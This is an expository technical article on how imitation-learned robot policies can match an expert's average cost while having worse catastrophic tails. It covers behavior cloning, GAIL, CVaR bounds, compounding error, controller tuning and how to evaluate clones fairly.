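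The choice of 20 favors behavior cloning. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million, so the bound is uninformative until there are tens of millions of demonstrations. This count is crude because many settings give nearly the same policy. Foster and colleagues use finite sets mainly to simplify the presentation, and they also give versions for infinite sets.

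The assumption that the expert is among the candidates seems harder to defend, at least when the expert is a person. If no candidate matches the expert exactly, the guarantee on average reward gains a term for the mismatch, and more demonstrations do not reduce it. A mismatch of 0.001 hardly matters for an average, but it would far exceed a limit of one in a million. Foster and colleagues satisfied the assumption in their experiments by giving the clone the same network design as the expert. They then compared average rewards, so we can't judge the worst runs from their measurements.

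### Where the factor 1/q comes from

GAIL compares occupancy measures instead of whole runs. Lacotte and colleagues proved a theorem about how much that comparison can miss. They measured the gap between two occupancy measures by Wasserstein distance, which is the least total effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, where effort means the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. They considered cost functions that change by at most one unit when the state and action change by one unit of distance. Under any such cost function, two policies whose occupancy measures are within δ of each other have average costs within δ of each other. (Here δ is a distance, not the failure probability of the previous theorem.)

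CVaR has no such guarantee. In the worst case over environments, policies and these cost functions, the learned policy's CVaR exceeds the expert's by at least δ/q. With δ = 0.1, this worst-case gap is at least 1 for the worst tenth of runs and at least 100 for the worst thousandth.

The factor 1/q comes from how CVaR weights runs. An ordinary average gives every run a weight of 1, while CVaR gives a weight of 1/q to each run in the worst fraction q and 0 to the rest. If every run costs δ more, the average and CVaR both rise by δ. But if the average rises by δ because only the worst fraction q of runs cost more, those runs cost δ/q more on average, so CVaR rises by δ/q.

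Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, proved a bound in the opposite direction. They directly compare the distributions of total reward, which is trajectory cost with the sign reversed. If those distributions are within ε in Wasserstein distance, the two policies' CVaRs differ by at most ε/q for any q. The proof sorts each policy's runs by cost and pairs them by rank, the costliest with the costliest and so on. The Wasserstein distance is the average gap over all the pairs. The difference in CVaR is at most the average gap over the worst fraction q of the pairs, which cannot exceed the Wasserstein distance divided by q.

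For the vial policies, 9,990 of the 10,000 pairs differ by 1, nine differ by 9,990, and in the remaining pair both policies break a vial. The average gap is 9.99.

| Worst share q | Actual difference in CVaR | Upper bound, 9.99/q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88.9 | 99.9 |
| 0.01 | 898.2 | 999 |
| 0.001 | 8,991 | 9,990 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 99,900 |

The bound is nearly exact in the first three rows because nine extra broken vials account for most of the distance. In the last row it is useless, since no run can cost more than 10,000. For the bound to guarantee that the copy's CVaR for the worst thousandth is within 10 of the expert's, the two cost distributions would have to be within 0.01 of each other, about a thousand times closer than they are.

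Lacotte and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply directly to standard GAIL, which uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead of the Wasserstein distance. It is also a worst-case result, so it is no reason to expect a GAIL policy's errors to fall mainly on its costliest runs.

### A clone without memory

As δ shrinks to zero, so does δ/q. A perfect match of occupancy measures also matches the tail if neither policy has memory, meaning that each chooses its action from the current state alone. The occupancy measure then determines the policy, because dividing the entry for a state and action by the total for that state gives π(a|s). Two memoryless policies with the same occupancy measure therefore act identically in every state they reach and have the same distribution of costs. If the expert has memory, matching its occupancy measure does not guarantee a match in the tail.

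Suppose a robot carries a vial of vaccine between two cold rooms in two legs. On each leg it can take a refrigerated corridor or a warm one, which exposes the vaccine to ten minutes of heat. The cost of a run is its total minutes of heat, and any run above 15 is catastrophic because the vaccine spoils. The expert takes the warm corridor exactly once per run and tosses a coin to choose which leg.

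The clone's input includes which leg it is on but not what it did before. In the demonstrations, the expert takes the warm corridor on half of the first legs and half of the second legs. The clone copies this by taking the warm corridor with probability one half on each leg, independently of its earlier choice.

| | Expert | Clone |
|---|---|---|
| No warm legs (cost 0) | never | 1/4 of runs |
| One warm leg (cost 10) | always | 1/2 of runs |
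| Two warm legs (cost 20) | never | 1/4 of runs |
| Average cost | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 10 | 20 |

The clone and the expert have identical occupancy measures and average costs, yet the clone spoils the vaccine in a quarter of its runs and the expert never does. More demonstrations won't help, because when a network's only input is the current leg, a 50% chance of the warm corridor gives the lowest possible negative log-likelihood. GAIL's classifier also takes one leg at a time as input. The warm corridor is equally common in both sets of runs, so the classifier can do no better than chance and gives the clone no training signal to change.

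Foster and colleagues' guarantee does not apply here because the expert isn't among the memoryless candidate policies. The total variation distance between the two policies' runs is 0.5, and comparing whole trips would make this difference obvious.

Matching the expert only on average can also produce rarer failures on longer trips. If a trip has 20 legs and the expert always takes exactly 10 warm ones, a clone that tosses a fair coin on each leg also averages 10, but it takes 15 or more in about 2% of its runs.

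### Experts that a memoryless policy can't match

Most imitation methods look for a memoryless policy. Lazzati and Metelli explain that this is enough to match averages, because every policy, with or without memory, has the same occupancy measure as some memoryless policy. The vaccine clone is one of these, but other memoryless policies are available. A robot that always takes the warm corridor on the first leg and never on the second would have a cost of 10 every time, matching the expert's costs exactly without copying its choices.

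Lazzati and Metelli constructed a three-step task in which even this workaround fails. At the second step, the agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. At the third, it can take a reward of 1 or decline it. The expert takes it exactly when it received 0 at the second step, so its total is always 1. By the third step, the state no longer shows which reward the agent received, so a memoryless policy can't base its choice on that reward. Whatever such a policy does, its total differs from the expert's in half of all runs. If it takes the last reward half the time, which matches the expert's occupancy measure, its totals are 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the same distribution as the number of warm legs in the vaccine example.

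They also measured the effect in simulation, on 50 randomly generated problems with two states, two actions and five steps. When the experts had memory, the average Wasserstein distance between the expert's rewards and those of ordinary behavior cloning fell from 0.099 with 20 demonstrations to 0.072 with 300, but only to 0.068 with 10,000. When the experts had no memory, it fell from 0.085 with 20 demonstrations to 0.003 with 10,000.

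The problems are tiny, and the distance covers the whole distribution instead of just the worst runs, so we can infer little about a real robot from the size of the error. But the error leveled off only for experts with memory, as the theory predicts. It also fell to nearly zero (0.005) for a version of behavior cloning that received the total reward so far as an input. This is one of several methods that try to match the expert's risk as well as its average. People certainly have memory, so a technician who has just carried a vaccine through a warm corridor will probably choose the cold one next.

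Allowing the clone to use its full history creates another problem, because the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the length of a run. Lazzati and Metelli proved that, for some tasks with S states and H steps, no method can reliably match the distribution of total reward in total variation distance from (S − 1)^(H−1) − 1 demonstrations. The expected distance is still at least 1/(2e), or about 0.18, even if the learner knows the reward function and exactly how the world responds to its actions. With three states and 21 steps, that number is 1,048,575 demonstrations. (With two states the formula gives zero, so the exponential growth starts at three.)

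In the theorem's hard case, the expert's last action can depend on everything that has happened before, and many possible histories never appear in the demonstrations, so the learner has to guess what the expert would do after them. The proof also relies on a reward function that gives every possible run a different total. Under total variation, two totals count as completely different even if they differ by a billionth, but a difference that small hardly matters to a laboratory that only wants to know whether a cost is above the limit. So the theorem doesn't show that matching the expert's catastrophe rate takes exponentially many demonstrations.

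Lazzati and Metelli argue for Wasserstein distance because it ignores tiny differences. They prove that if the learner knows the reward function and how the world responds, a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/ε² is enough to get within ε in this distance. But the resulting bound on the error in CVaR, the average over the worst fraction q of runs, still includes a factor of 1/q. Keeping the same guaranteed error while going from the worst tenth to the worst thousandth therefore requires an ε one hundred times smaller, which means 10,000 times as many demonstrations under their bound. Another method might need fewer.

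### Clones with lighter tails

All of these arguments allow a clone to have a worse tail than its expert, but none of them implies that it will. The bound on total variation is symmetric, so a clone within 0.01 of an expert that crashes in 1% of its runs may never crash. In Lazzati and Metelli's three-step task, a memoryless policy that always takes the last reward counts as failing to match the expert, even though its total is 1 or 2 and it never does worse than the expert.

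Lacotte and colleagues saw a hint of this in their experiments on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They designed a learner to match the expert's risk. Its VaR, the cost at which the worst 30% of runs begin, was −6,355, compared with −6,129 for the expert, where lower is better. The CVaRs, the average costs of those worst runs, were practically equal at −5,595 and −5,590. But these figures come from the best ten of the last hundred policies in each training run, chosen separately for each measure, so they overstate the learner's performance. Averaged over all hundred policies, the learner's VaR was −5,709, clearly worse than the expert's.

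A more ordinary reason for a lighter tail is that the clone may not copy the expert's mistakes. Suppose a technician's hand slips and drops the vial on one trip in 10,000. A clone that always takes the technician's most common action will hold on to the vial in every situation where the technician usually does, so it avoids these accidents. A clone that samples actions with the technician's probabilities would still drop about one vial in 10,000.

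## How small action errors grow into catastrophic runs

A clone that avoids the technician's slips still makes other errors, and each error changes what it observes next. Suppose the robot is lowering a vial into a rack, and a reflection in the camera image makes it move the gripper 1 mm too far to the left. The technician was occasionally 1 mm off too, so a few demonstrations contain the right correction, but the clone has learned it poorly and moves further left. The vial is now 3 mm off center, farther than in any demonstration. Nothing in the training data determines what the network does there, and it moves another 4 mm. The vial catches on the rack and starts to tip. A technician who took over now could still save the vial, but not after it slides out of the gripper a few steps later.

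Engineers call this process compounding error. It starts with covariate shift, when the inputs in operation differ from those in training. This shift can occur even in familiar positions. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury et al., 2021) describes a self-driving car that learns to stop at a yellow light and receives its own previous action as an input. Drivers who are braking usually keep braking, so the previous action predicts the next one well. If a driver changes pedals at one step in 50, a network that repeats the previous action is right 98% of the time on held-out demonstrations. But once the network brakes by mistake, the previous action it receives at the next step is braking, so it brakes again.

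### Growth with the square of the run's length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the number of steps. Their derivation assumes that a run has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let ε be the probability, averaged over the steps of the expert's runs, that the clone would choose a different action from the expert's.

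1. Until its first wrong action, the clone behaves exactly as the expert would. Adding up the error probabilities of all T steps shows that the chance of any wrong action in the run is at most εT.
2. After a wrong action, the worst case is that every remaining step costs 1, which adds at most T.
3. The average extra cost is therefore at most εT times T.

In symbols, with J for the average trajectory cost:

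J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

With ε = 0.00001, the extra cost is at most 0.1 for a run of 100 steps and at most 10 for a run of 1,000 steps.

Some tasks reach this limit. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which the clone's average cost is exactly (1 − εT)·J(expert) + εT². This formula can arise when all the errors fall on the first step. A fraction εT of the runs then goes wrong immediately and incurs the maximum cost, T, while the rest match the expert. With 1,000 steps and ε = 0.00001, 1% of runs incur a cost of 1,000 each.

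The extra cost in this example comes entirely from the tail. The same holds more generally under these assumptions, because at most a fraction εT of runs contain any wrong action. Another example, which Ross and colleagues credit to Kääriäinen (2006), is a program that predicts a sequence, using each output as input for the next. One slip makes the outputs wrong until a second slip makes them right again. With a slip rate of 0.1% and sequences of 100 outputs, the average number of wrong outputs is 4.7, rather than the 0.1 it would be if each slip affected only one output. All the wrong outputs fall in fewer than one in ten sequences, which average about 50 each.

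The first step of the derivation also limits catastrophes directly:

P(Z > L) for the clone ≤ P(Z > L) for the expert + εT

Like the bound on total variation distance, this one is weak because it treats every deviation from the expert as a possible disaster, although most are probably harmless. If the expert never fails and a trip takes 500 steps, guaranteeing at most one catastrophic trip in 36,500 requires an ε below one in 18 million.

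### When recovery helps

Costs grow more slowly if mistakes can be undone. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of a run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now compare the clone with a hybrid that hands control to the expert just before the last step. The two differ only if the clone would choose wrongly at that step, so the difference in average cost is at most u times the probability of a wrong choice there. Moving the handover back one step at a time, until the expert controls the whole run, gives

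J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u stays small however long the run is, and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. But Ross and colleagues proved this bound for a different ε, the policy's error rate in the states that the policy itself visits. Behavior cloning controls the error rate only in the expert's states.

Spencer and colleagues connected the two error rates by assuming that no state is more than C times as common in the clone's runs as in the expert's. With ε measured on the demonstrations, the extra cost is then at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. For 1,000 steps, ε = 0.00001, u = 5 and C = 10, this lowers the bound from 10 to 0.5. If the clone can reach states that the expert never visits, C is infinite and only T²ε remains. They suspect that many real tasks fall into the middle category, where C is finite, when there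 is plenty of data. They also describe an easy category, in which the learner can represent the expert exactly and enough data drives ε to zero. Common benchmarks fell into this easy category, and plain behavior cloning did very well on them, so good scores on those benchmarks are weak evidence of performance on harder tasks.

Sorting parcels probably has a small u, since a robot that misses a box can try again. Carrying vials doesn't, because opening the gripper once at the wrong time can break the vial, no matter who controls the robot afterward. A task can also have a small u in most states and a very large one in a few. The average cost then looks fine as long as the clone rarely reaches those states.

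### Recoveries that the demonstrations never show

Suppose someone bumps the laboratory bench in one of 10,000 expert runs, and the technician always steadies the vial in time. The chance that a set of 240 demonstrations contains at least one such run is

1 − 0.9999²⁴⁰ ≈ 2.4%

The clone's training data almost certainly contain no example of the recovery. A thousand demonstrations raise the chance of at least one example to 9.5%. Reaching 95% takes about 30,000 demonstrations, or 15 years of work for a technician who carries 2,000 vials a year. Even then the data may contain only one or two examples, which have very little weight in a loss averaged over all the demonstrations.

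If the clone drops the vial whenever someone bumps the bench, it has one catastrophic run in 10,000 and its expert has none. Testing the clone's predictions on another 240 demonstrations would probably not reveal this, because they too have a 97.6% chance of containing no bump. The clone may still respond correctly to a bump by generalizing from similar situations, but neither data set can show whether it does.

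The clone can also reach states that are missing from the demonstrations because the expert is too skilled to enter them. A steady-handed technician never holds a vial 3 mm off center, so collecting more ordinary demonstrations won't show the clone how to recover from that position. A clumsier technician who always recovers might be a better teacher in this respect.

A driving experiment shows how much this drift can matter. In *Rectify, Don't Regret*, Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026) trained a network on recorded traffic to predict a car's path over the next six seconds, then let a simulated car follow the predictions on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. The car left the road in 1.02% of cases when the network predicted the whole path once from a recorded position, 1.13% when it made a new prediction every two seconds, and 5.65% when it made one every half second. In the last case,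 11 of the 12 predictions started from positions that the network's own earlier predictions had produced.

The collision rate fell from 2.97% to 2.49% as predictions became more frequent, then rose to 3.95% at the highest prediction rate. The initial drop was expected, since more frequent predictions use fresher information. When the same kind of network was also trained on positions it had drifted into, the off-road rate at the highest setting fell by 67%, which suggests that most of the problem came from the lack of such positions in the original training data. The surrounding cars replayed their recorded paths, so the collision figures are less realistic than the off-road ones.

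### Exponential growth with continuous actions

The T²ε bound relies on the clone choosing exactly the expert's action most of the time. That is possible when actions are discrete, such as the next word in a sentence or a move in chess. But a robot's action is usually a list of real numbers, which a network almost never reproduces exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give an example in which a learner comes within about 1/n of the right action after n samples but has a 100% chance of not matching it exactly. In that case ε is 1 and the bound is T², which is uninformative because a run's cost can't exceed T.

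They proved that the error in operation can then grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in systems that look harmless. Their assumptions are generous to the learner:

- The expert is deterministic and smooth, so that a small change in state changes its action only slightly.
- The system is stable both with the expert in control and with no control at all. The effect of a small push dies away exponentially in both cases.
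- The learner has complete, noise-free demonstrations but doesn't know how the system responds to actions, and it can't experiment or ask the expert for more.
- The learned policy is "simple". It has no memory, its average action varies smoothly with the state, and any random noise it adds is the same in every state.

For some systems of this kind, the learner can reduce its action error on the demonstrations to some η, but its extra cost in operation over T steps is at least a constant times 1.05^T·η, up to a ceiling. Until it reaches that ceiling, this lower bound grows by a factor of about 130 every 100 steps. The theorem covers every method that learns from demonstrations alone and produces a simple policy, including behavior cloning. It doesn't apply to GAIL, which normally uses a simulator during training.

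The core of the proof is a pair of systems that look identical in the demonstrations. With one choice of numbers it works as follows. A gripper follows a path, and its sideways deviation x is zero in every demonstration. If the clone copies the expert's actions along the path, the deviation changes at each step according to

System 1: new x = (1.2 + a)·x

System 2: new x = (−0.95 + a)·x

where a is the strength of the clone's own reaction to a sideways deviation. The expert uses a = −1.2 in system 1 and a = 0.95 in system 2, which removes any deviation in a single step. The demonstrations contain no deviation, so they don't show which system the clone is in or how it should react.

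The two multipliers always differ by 2.15, so at least one of them has a size of 1.075 or more. The best compromise, a = −0.125, gives exactly that size in both systems. With this compromise, if an imperfectly learned action pushes the gripper 0.01 mm off its path, the deviation grows to 14 mm after 100 steps. If a clone uses system 1's reaction in system 2, the same push grows to 21 mm after ten steps. Doing nothing would be safe, because deviations in system 2 die away by themselves, and in system 1 a natural link between the two directions of motion eventually brings the gripper back. But copying the expert's actions along the path cancels that link.

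Simchowitz and colleagues built such a system in simulation and found that random actions led to smaller deviations than any learned policy. They designed the system to be difficult, so this doesn't mean that ordinary robots would do better with random actions. The theorem shows that such systems exist but doesn't show how common they are. In this version of the result, the large errors occur in a fixed share of runs, so a modest number of tests would reveal them.

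The exponential growth doesn't occur if the clone happens to keep the real system stable. Suppose a push of one unit fades by 10% per step under the clone's control, and a change of one unit in the state changes the clone's action by at most one unit. The extra cost is then at most 30 times the clone's total action error on the demonstrations, however long the run. An engineer who knows how the system responds can restrict training to policies that stabilize it. Demonstrations that spread out enough around the usual path also help, because they show how the expert corrects small deviations. With such demonstrations, the extra cost for a given action error grows at most in proportion to the run length T. Policies that aren't simple can also avoid exponential growth, for example by committing to several actions at a time.

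None of these policy designs helps in general if the system is unstable without the expert, like a pole balanced on a fingertip. For some of these systems, the error can double at every step regardless of the learning method or type of policy, so an error of one millionth reaches full size in 20 steps. The proof needs a system with many dimensions, about 43 for a run of 100 steps.

With discrete actions, the growth is at most polynomial in T. That is reassuring when a language model picks words from a fixed vocabulary, but less so when engineers round a robot's movements to a grid, because the rounding error can still grow exponentially, like any other small error.

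### How the motors amplify errors

Whether an action error grows or fades also depends on the machinery that carries out the action. Many robot policies output a target position, and a controller turns it into a motor force. Apart from a correction for gravity, the usual rule is

force = Kp·(target − position) − Kd·velocity

Kp is the controller's stiffness and Kd is its damping. If the clone's target is wrong by ξ, the force is wrong by Kp·ξ, so a stiff controller turns a small target error into a large force error. Damping slows the resulting movement.

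Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, tested how a controller's stiffness and damping affect behavior cloning. Changing these settings would normally change the demonstrations, so they recorded motor forces in simulation and calculated the target positions that would produce nearly the same movements under each controller. On all six tasks, clones succeeded significantly more often with low stiffness and high damping, although their validation loss (the imitation error on held-back demonstrations) was higher. To isolate the cause, they added random noise as large as the clones' typical errors to fixed sequences of actions and replayed them. The soft, heavily damped controllers still succeeded most of the time, while the stiff ones failed completely.

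They also collected 100 new demonstrations on a real robot arm for each of four controllers and trained a clone on each set. The soft, heavily damped controller again had the highest success rate. This result matters for existing robots because several large public data sets, including DROID, appear to come from stiff controllers.

Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, worked out the theory for a single joint. If the action errors are independent from step to step, with strength σ², the variance of the position error settles at

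σ²·Kp/(2·Kd)

Doubling the stiffness doubles the variance, and doubling the damping halves it. Seo also trained clones to move a can in simulation, with three training runs per controller. A run counted as a failure if the joints strayed more than a set distance from the expert's path. The ratios in the second column follow from the paper's settings.

| Controller | Stiffness divided by damping | Validation loss | Failed runs |
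|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, heavily damped | 1.8 | 0.679 | 0% |
| Stiff, heavily damped | 3.5 | 0.382 | 1.3% |
| Soft, lightly damped | 7.1 | 0.714 | 21.3% |
| Stiff, lightly damped | 14.1 | 0.270 | 89.3% |

The clones with the lowest validation loss failed most often, and the failure rate rose steadily with the ratio of stiffness to damping. The exact percentages depend heavily on the chosen distance of 4.6, since the average peak deviation ranged only from 2.75 to 6.00. Comparing the losses is also slightly unfair, because a soft controller needs targets farther from the current position to produce the same force, so the same relative error gives a larger loss. This is another reason not to choose a controller by its loss.

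These rates measure ordinary failures rather than rare ones. Under Seo's assumptions, the position error has a light tail, with the probability of exceeding a distance r falling at least as fast as e^(−r²/(2V)) for a fixed V. A light tail can still lead to many failures if the error limit is small. In Seo's simulation of a single joint, moving from the soft, heavily damped controller to the stiff, lightly damped one raised the variance fourfold and the failure rate from 1% to 75%.

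### Checkpoints with similar losses and different rewards

Engineers had noticed earlier that validation loss is a poor guide to performance. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023), Block, Foster and colleagues cloned experts on five simulated bodies, including a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. To make the problem as easy as they could, they used a deterministic network as the expert, let the clone use the same design, and gave it 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each.

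The validation loss fell smoothly during training, but the reward from running the network swung widely. On the walker, the reward changed sharply even between versions of the network one training update apart. The team also took a well-performing checkpoint (a saved version of the network) and shifted its weights slightly in two directions. The loss barely changed, but the average reward over 20 runs varied erratically.

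The swings persisted with fresh demonstrations at every update, so a lack of data couldn't explain them. They also persisted with larger networks, different designs and standard ways of preventing overfitting. Block and colleagues traced them to the random choice of training examples in each update. That choice shifts the weights slightly, which changes each action slightly, and the body's movement amplifies the change over hundreds of steps. Larger batches of examples and smaller updates reduced the swings but slowed training. Averaging the weights over recent updates worked about as well and took almost no extra computation.

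Spencer and colleagues found that standard benchmarks are easy for behavior cloning, but they assume that training drives the error to zero. In practice a small error remains, and these bodies can amplify it. This result and theirs both hold if some checkpoints copy the expert very well and neighboring checkpoints don't.

Later work suggests that noise in training is only part of the problem. Averaging the weights can remove random swings, but it can't teach the clone a reaction that the demonstrations don't contain. In the 32-step simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, the cost in operation rose over a training run while the validation loss fell, so choosing checkpoints by loss would have favored the worse ones. The same reversal appeared in the 2026 experiments between clones that used different controllers.

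An estimate of catastrophic runs for one checkpoint may not hold for the next, even if their losses are nearly equal. The 2023 experiments can't show how much the rare failures vary, because a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs usually won't appear in 20 runs per checkpoint. But if the average changes this much, the tail probably changes too.

### Random amplification and heavy tails

In Seo's model, the controller amplifies errors by the same amount throughout the run. Real amplification probably varies, since a vial above an empty table is much easier to control than one touching the edge of a rack. *DRAP* (Ludwig, 2026) estimates this variation for vision-language-action models, which are large robot policies that follow written instructions. For each moment of a demonstration, the method fits a simple linear model to the neighboring steps and calculates how much a small deviation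 could grow in one step. This score leaves out the policy's reaction to the deviation, so Ludwig uses it to rank moments by risk, not to test stability.

Random variation in amplification can produce a heavy tail in the strict sense. Suppose an error doubles with probability 0.2 at each step and otherwise halves, and each step also adds a little noise. The average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so errors shrink by 20% per step on average, but occasionally several doublings come close together and make an error much larger.

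To see how often, let r be the chance that an error ever reaches twice its starting size. It either doubles at once, with probability p, or halves first and then has to double twice overall:

r = p + (1 − p)·r²

For p below one half, the relevant solution is r = p/(1 − p). Growing by a factor of 2^k means gaining k doublings overall, which has probability r^k. Writing x for 2^k turns this into a power law:

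P(growth by a factor of x) = x^(−κ), with κ = log₂((1 − p)/p)

Kesten (1973), in *Random difference equations and renewal theory for products of random matrices*, proved that under broad conditions a process with random multipliers and fresh noise has a power-law tail. Here the noise leaves the exponent κ unchanged. (Because the multipliers are exactly 2 and 1/2, the tail can wobble around the power law instead of following it smoothly.)

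The exponent is 3.17 for p = 0.1 and 2 for p = 0.2. Ignoring constant factors, which differ somewhat between the two cases, an error exceeds 100 times the noise scale about once in 2.2 million steps for p = 0.1 and once in 10,000 for p = 0.2. Such errors become roughly 200 times as frequent, although the average multiplier rises only from 0.65 to 0.8. With a fixed multiplier of 0.8 and normally distributed noise, the chance of such an error would be less than one in 10⁷⁰⁰.

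This calculation is an illustration, not a model of any particular robot. It assumes that doublings are independent of one another and of the size of the error, and that errors can grow without limit. A real gripper can only move so far, so the power law holds over a limited range at best.

One result about imitation has a similar structure. Simchowitz and colleagues extended their theorem to policies whose randomness depends on the state. Large errors still occur for some systems, but with very low probability, an effect they compare to a gambler's ruin. The gripper with two possible systems shows how this can happen. Suppose the clone tosses a coin at every step to choose between the reactions −1.2 and 0.95. The deviation vanishes if it picks the right one and grows to 2.15 times its size otherwise.

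After ten steps, the coin-tossing clone's deviation of 0.01 mm has grown to 21 mm in one run out of 1,024 and disappeared in all the others. The clone that always uses the compromise reaction has a deviation of 0.02 mm in every run. The average size of the deviation is about the same for both clones, but only the coin-tossing clone has already broken a vial.

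## Comparing a learned policy with its expert

Comparing the worst runs of those two clones would reveal the difference that their average deviation hides. But choices that hardly affect an average can reverse a comparison of tails, so the evaluator should settle them in this order:

1. Fix one cost function, and the limit above which a run counts as catastrophic.
2. Fix the starting conditions and the maximum run length, and use both for the policy and the expert.
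3. Decide what a run costs if it ends early.
4. Decide which training runs and which checkpoints to test.
5. Run both policies and keep every result.
6. Report the whole distribution of costs as well as the averages.

### Choices that can reverse the result

The evaluator sets the limit for a catastrophic run before seeing the results, because someone who has seen them can pick a limit that gives the outcome they want. Suppose the expert's worst run cost 1,050 and the clone's worst run cost 950. A limit of 1,000 makes only the expert's run catastrophic, while a limit of 900 makes both catastrophic.

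The cost function has to measure damage. GAIL's classifier produces a cost-like score during training, but that score measures how little the policy resembles the expert, and the classifier changes with every update. Scores for policies from separate training runs would be on different scales.

The fairest way to handle starting conditions is to test both policies from every starting position. If the evaluator picks 500 positions for the vial, the expert and the clone each make one trip from each position. The evaluator can then list the positions from which only the clone fails, which is more useful for repairs than two separate failure rates. If the expert is a human technician, alternating the runs helps keep changes in daylight from favoring either policy. The technician should also work the robot's own gripper by remote control. Otherwise the technician may break fewer vials only because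 a hand grips them better than the robot does.

Many policies output a mean action and a spread, then sample the actual action at random. An evaluator can keep that randomness or always use the mean action, but has to run each policy the way the laboratory would use it. If the expert uses its mean actions while the clone samples, the clone makes extra errors that are not caused by imperfect copying.

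The maximum run length matters because some errors take hundreds of steps to grow. A robot can also avoid breaking vials by freezing above the rack until time runs out, so unfinished runs need their own cost.

It is even easier to get the tail wrong when runs end early. Suppose the vial robot's usual trip takes 100 steps at a cost of 0.1 each, for a total of 10. If the software stops the run when the vial breaks at step 20, without adding a cost for the broken vial, the recorded total is 2 and the run looks like the best trip of the day. The evaluator has to add the cost of the failure or assign the maximum cost to each remaining step.

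In simulated walking tasks, the total reward can hide a late fall. Hopper gives the robot a reward for each step it stays upright, and a fall ends the run. A fall at step 100 of 1,000 loses about 90% of the reward, but one at step 950 loses only 5%, so the run can look ordinary. Researchers who care about falls should count them separately from the reward.

### Training runs and checkpoints

An engineer who plans to install a particular network needs to test that network, but evaluating a training method requires testing several networks trained from different random seeds (the numbers that set the initial weights and the order of the training examples). Suppose a laboratory trains ten clones, nine of which never break a vial, while the tenth breaks one in 100. Their average rate is one in 1,000, but whichever clone the laboratory installs will break either no vials or one in 100, so the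 report should give each clone's results separately.

Choosing a checkpoint requires the same care, since neighboring checkpoints can perform very differently. Evaluators should fix the selection rule in advance and exclude the runs used for selection from the final result. Suppose an engineer saves 20 checkpoints that each break a vial on one trip in 100, and tests each on 50 trips. Each checkpoint has a 60% chance of finishing without a breakage, so about 12 of the 20 will have perfect records. Whichever of these the engineer picks, its perfect record is luck, and the engineer needs fresh runs to estimate its breakage rate.

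### Separating a shift from a worse tail

A plot of the share of runs above each cost, with the shares on a logarithmic scale, makes rare failures easy to see. In a histogram, a single broken vial in 10,000 trips is easy to miss because its bar is one ten-thousandth of the total height. The report should also give the number of runs above the limit, the mean, and CVaR at several values of q. It should include a file with every run's cost so that readers can calculate other cost statistics.

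Three hypothetical clones show how to distinguish a shift in all costs from a worse tail. Each makes ten trips with an average cost of 13, compared with 10 for the expert.

| | Costs of ten runs, in order | Mean | CVaR, worst tenth | CVaR minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Slow clone | 11, 12, 12, 13, 13, 13, 13, 14, 14, 15 | 13 | 15 | 2 |
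| Erratic clone | 9, 11, 11, 13, 13, 13, 13, 15, 15, 17 | 13 | 17 | 4 |
| Clumsy clone | 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 42 | 13 | 42 | 29 |

Subtracting the mean shows that the slow clone has the same tail as the expert, shifted up by 3. A quantile plot distinguishes the erratic clone's wider spread from the clumsy clone's one terrible run. To make the plot, the evaluator sorts both sets of costs, pairs them by rank, and plots each pair with the expert's cost on the horizontal axis and the clone's on the vertical axis. If the sets differ in size, the evaluator can pair matching percentiles instead. If the policies have the same cost distribution, the points lie close to the diagonal.

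The slow clone's points lie on a line 3 above the diagonal. The erratic clone's points lie on a line twice as steep, because all of its costs are more spread out. Nine of the clumsy clone's points lie exactly on the diagonal, and the last lies 30 above it. People usually mean this last pattern when they say that a clone matches its expert but occasionally fails badly.

Dividing CVaR minus the mean by the standard deviation also removes the effect of a wider spread, but it badly understates the difference between the two policies. The ratio is 1.8 for the expert and only 3.0 for the clumsy clone, because one terrible run inflates the standard deviation as well as the CVaR.

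CVaR minus the mean can also miss frequent failures. If a robot breaks a vial on every trip, its CVaR and its mean are both 10,000 and the difference is zero. Once failures are more common than the worst share q, further failures raise the mean but not CVaR, so the difference shrinks. It should therefore be reported alongside the count of catastrophic runs, not in place of it. The difference is mainly useful for diagnosis, because a policy that exceeds the limit too often is unacceptable whether its tail has grown or all its costs have shifted.

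### Demonstrations without the failures

People who collect demonstrations often discard failed attempts, such as dropping a vial, so that the robot doesn't learn to imitate them. This is sensible for training, but reusing the remaining demonstrations as a sample of the expert's runs makes the tail of the expert's trajectory costs look lighter than it is.

Suppose a technician carries one vial on each of 1,020 trips and breaks 20, and the collector keeps only the 1,000 successful trips. The data contain no breakages, although the technician breaks about 2% of vials. A clone that breaks 1% would look much worse than the technician even though it breaks vials about half as often.

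Filtering also makes the job look easier. Suppose that in 50 of 1,000 attempts the vial starts wedged in a corner of the tray, and the technician fails in half of those and in no others. After the collector removes the 25 failures, wedged vials make up 2.6% of the data instead of 5%. An evaluator who draws test positions from the demonstrations would give the clone about half as many hard cases as it will meet in use.

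The evaluator should ask how many attempts the collector discarded and why. If the log is complete, the expert's failure rate is failures divided by attempts. But an operator may abandon a trip as soon as it looks bad and start again without recording it. It is safer to have the expert perform new test runs under the same conditions as the clone, which is easy when the expert is a program but expensive when it is a surgeon.

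### The 2017 comparison of GAIL with its experts

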